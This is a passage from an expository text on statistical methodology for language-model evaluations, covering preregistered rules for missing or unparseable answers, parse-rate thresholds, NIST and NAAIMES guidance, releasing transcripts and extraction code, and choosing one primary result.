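An evaluator who chooses a rule after seeing the results may favour the one that gives the preferred conclusion, even unintentionally. Jhang avoided this by publishing the rule for missing answers before the main data collection. Jhang first tested each hypothesis on the complete data. Where answers were probabilities between 0 and 100, Jhang then replaced the missing ones with the extreme values least favourable to the finding and repeated the test. A finding counted as confirmed only if it passed both tests, and Jhang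 published both results.

Only 21 of the 22,212 answers planned for this stage were missing. Of 45 tests, 12 were statistically significant on the complete data, and 11 remained so after the missing answers were filled in. The test that lost significance checked whether asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its low setting, for five weighted estimates instead of one changed how well it could set aside a known outcome when reconstructing an earlier prediction.

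On the 89 items with complete answers, the change was +1.64 points (p = 0.011). With the 90th item filled in, it was +1.14 points (p = 0.17). The added item must have contributed about −43 points, which is probably more extreme than the real answer would have been. Still, a single missing item can determine whether a small effect is significant. The largest effect, 10.7 points for gpt-oss-120b, fell only to 10.0.

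A study can depart from its plan even when the rule is fixed beforehand. After a file error, Jhang decided during the study to keep 359 completed answers, and disclosed this as a departure from the plan. Readers could recognise it as a departure because the plan was published.

An evaluator can also set a minimum parse rate in advance and say what will happen to a model that falls below it. Karmakar and Chatterjee's minimum of 80%, for example, would remove V from the comparison, while a minimum of 50% would keep it. If the evaluator chose between them after seeing the scores, the threshold would offer little protection against bias.

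A sensible threshold depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose V's parsed outputs are still unsafe at 8%, but its parse rate p can vary. V is certain to be safer than T only if its upper bound is below T's lower bound of 9.9%:

0.08p + (1 − p) < 0.099

This requires p to be above 97.9%. Even a rule that allows at most 5% of outputs to fail parsing would not secure V's two-point lead. Guedes de Souza and Panisson mark a result as unreliable if it covers fewer than 30 questions. Their 71 common GPQA questions meet that minimum but make up only 36% of the test, so a minimum count can't replace a minimum parse rate.

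Evaluators need to see some outputs before they write good rules. The NAAIMES guide recommends exploring with a handful of test items, tuning the procedure on a larger set and keeping a separate set for the final results. The tuning set is the right place to develop a parser, using outputs from every model in the comparison. An exploratory set of five items would be too small, because a failure that affects 5% of outputs has only about a 23% chance of appearing in it.

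### Official guidance and software defaults

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's practices are preliminary and voluntary.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results would let readers find the common subset, but only if the file marks missing labels as missing. If it records a zero for both wrong and unreadable answers, readers can't tell them apart.

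The NAAIMES guide gives more detailed advice on records. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, and to sort failures into categories such as formatting errors and subtle refusals. It also tells them to score every model's outputs by the same criteria. But it does not say whether to count an output without a label as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out of the score. Two evaluators could therefore follow all this advice and still publish different rates from the same outputs.

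The guide also recommends established evaluation software, such as Inspect and Moonshot, to reduce coding errors. An evaluator who relies on it may adopt its default treatment of missing labels without noticing. That default can depend on the version and the scoring function, so readers can't tell from the software's name which rule applied.

The safest way to find out how the scorer handles unparseable outputs is to run it on a few invented examples before the test. These should include a blank reply, a reply cut off mid-sentence, a refusal, a clear answer in the wrong format and a malformed judge verdict. The evaluator can then report which of them change the numerator, the denominator or both, along with the software version. This check takes a few minutes and also catches errors in the evaluator's own code.

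### Raw outputs and extraction code

Readers who suspect that the parser misread the outputs need the full text of those outputs and the code that extracted the labels, because they can't check this from counts and item-level labels. With both, they can fix the parser and recalculate every model's scores without paying to run the test again. The code also shows which rule the evaluator applied, which may differ from the description. For example, in the arithmetic study by Srivastava and colleagues, the stated rule excluded parsing failures, but the published pseudocode counted every response.

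Full transcripts can also reveal harm that a final score misses. The Princeton University comment reports that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in records of AI agents doing customer service tasks. It recommends that NIST treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents, not just as a way to let others repeat the work. Gringras has released all the code, data and prompts from his study.

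This is harder when a test asks for dangerous information. An answer that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous in a research archive. Test questions may also need protection, because later scores will be too high if developers train models on them. The NAAIMES guide therefore suggests keeping some questions or answers private.

When outputs are too harmful to publish, the evaluator can still report each one's outcome, length and stop reason, along with a code number for its prompt. Readers can calculate every rate from these data without seeing any harmful text. The evaluator can release the extraction code with invented examples of each kind of failure, and let independent researchers check the real outputs under a confidentiality agreement. The sample they read should include parsed outputs as well as failures. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld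 text so that the researchers can confirm that nobody has changed it.

Sensitive content in some outputs is a poor reason to withhold all of them. The answers to a bias test such as BBQ are rarely dangerous, and evaluators can usually publish them in full.

### One primary result

Publishing several rates gives people more numbers to quote selectively. A company could advertise Gemini 3 Pro's first place under one rule without mentioning its fifth place under the other. Gringras repeated his analysis under 384 combinations of analytic choices, which helps check whether a conclusion holds but would also give someone looking for a flattering result many to choose from.

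Evaluators can limit this problem by naming one primary rule before the test and explaining why it fits their question. NAAIMES describes a strict form of preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve a draft report of the results before they start work on the model. That draft would have to include the empty results tables, and so it would have to specify the denominators.

The best primary rule depends on the question. If a company wants to know how often its moderation software will fail to get a usable verdict, it should count every parse failure as a failure and test with its own parser and token limit. If researchers want to know how often a model gives dangerous help, they can count blank replies as safe but should read the truncated ones. For a test of social bias, excluding unreadable answers may be reasonable as long as the parse rate and the bounds appear beside the score.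 Guedes de Souza and Panisson similarly distinguish a model's ability to answer within a token limit from its ability to answer with enough tokens, and consider both worth measuring.

Evaluators should put the primary result first in the study's summary. If another plausible rule reverses the ranking, they should report that in the same sentence, because many people won't read further. Reporting only one number would not prevent selective quotation, since an evaluator could try several rules in private and publish the most favourable result.
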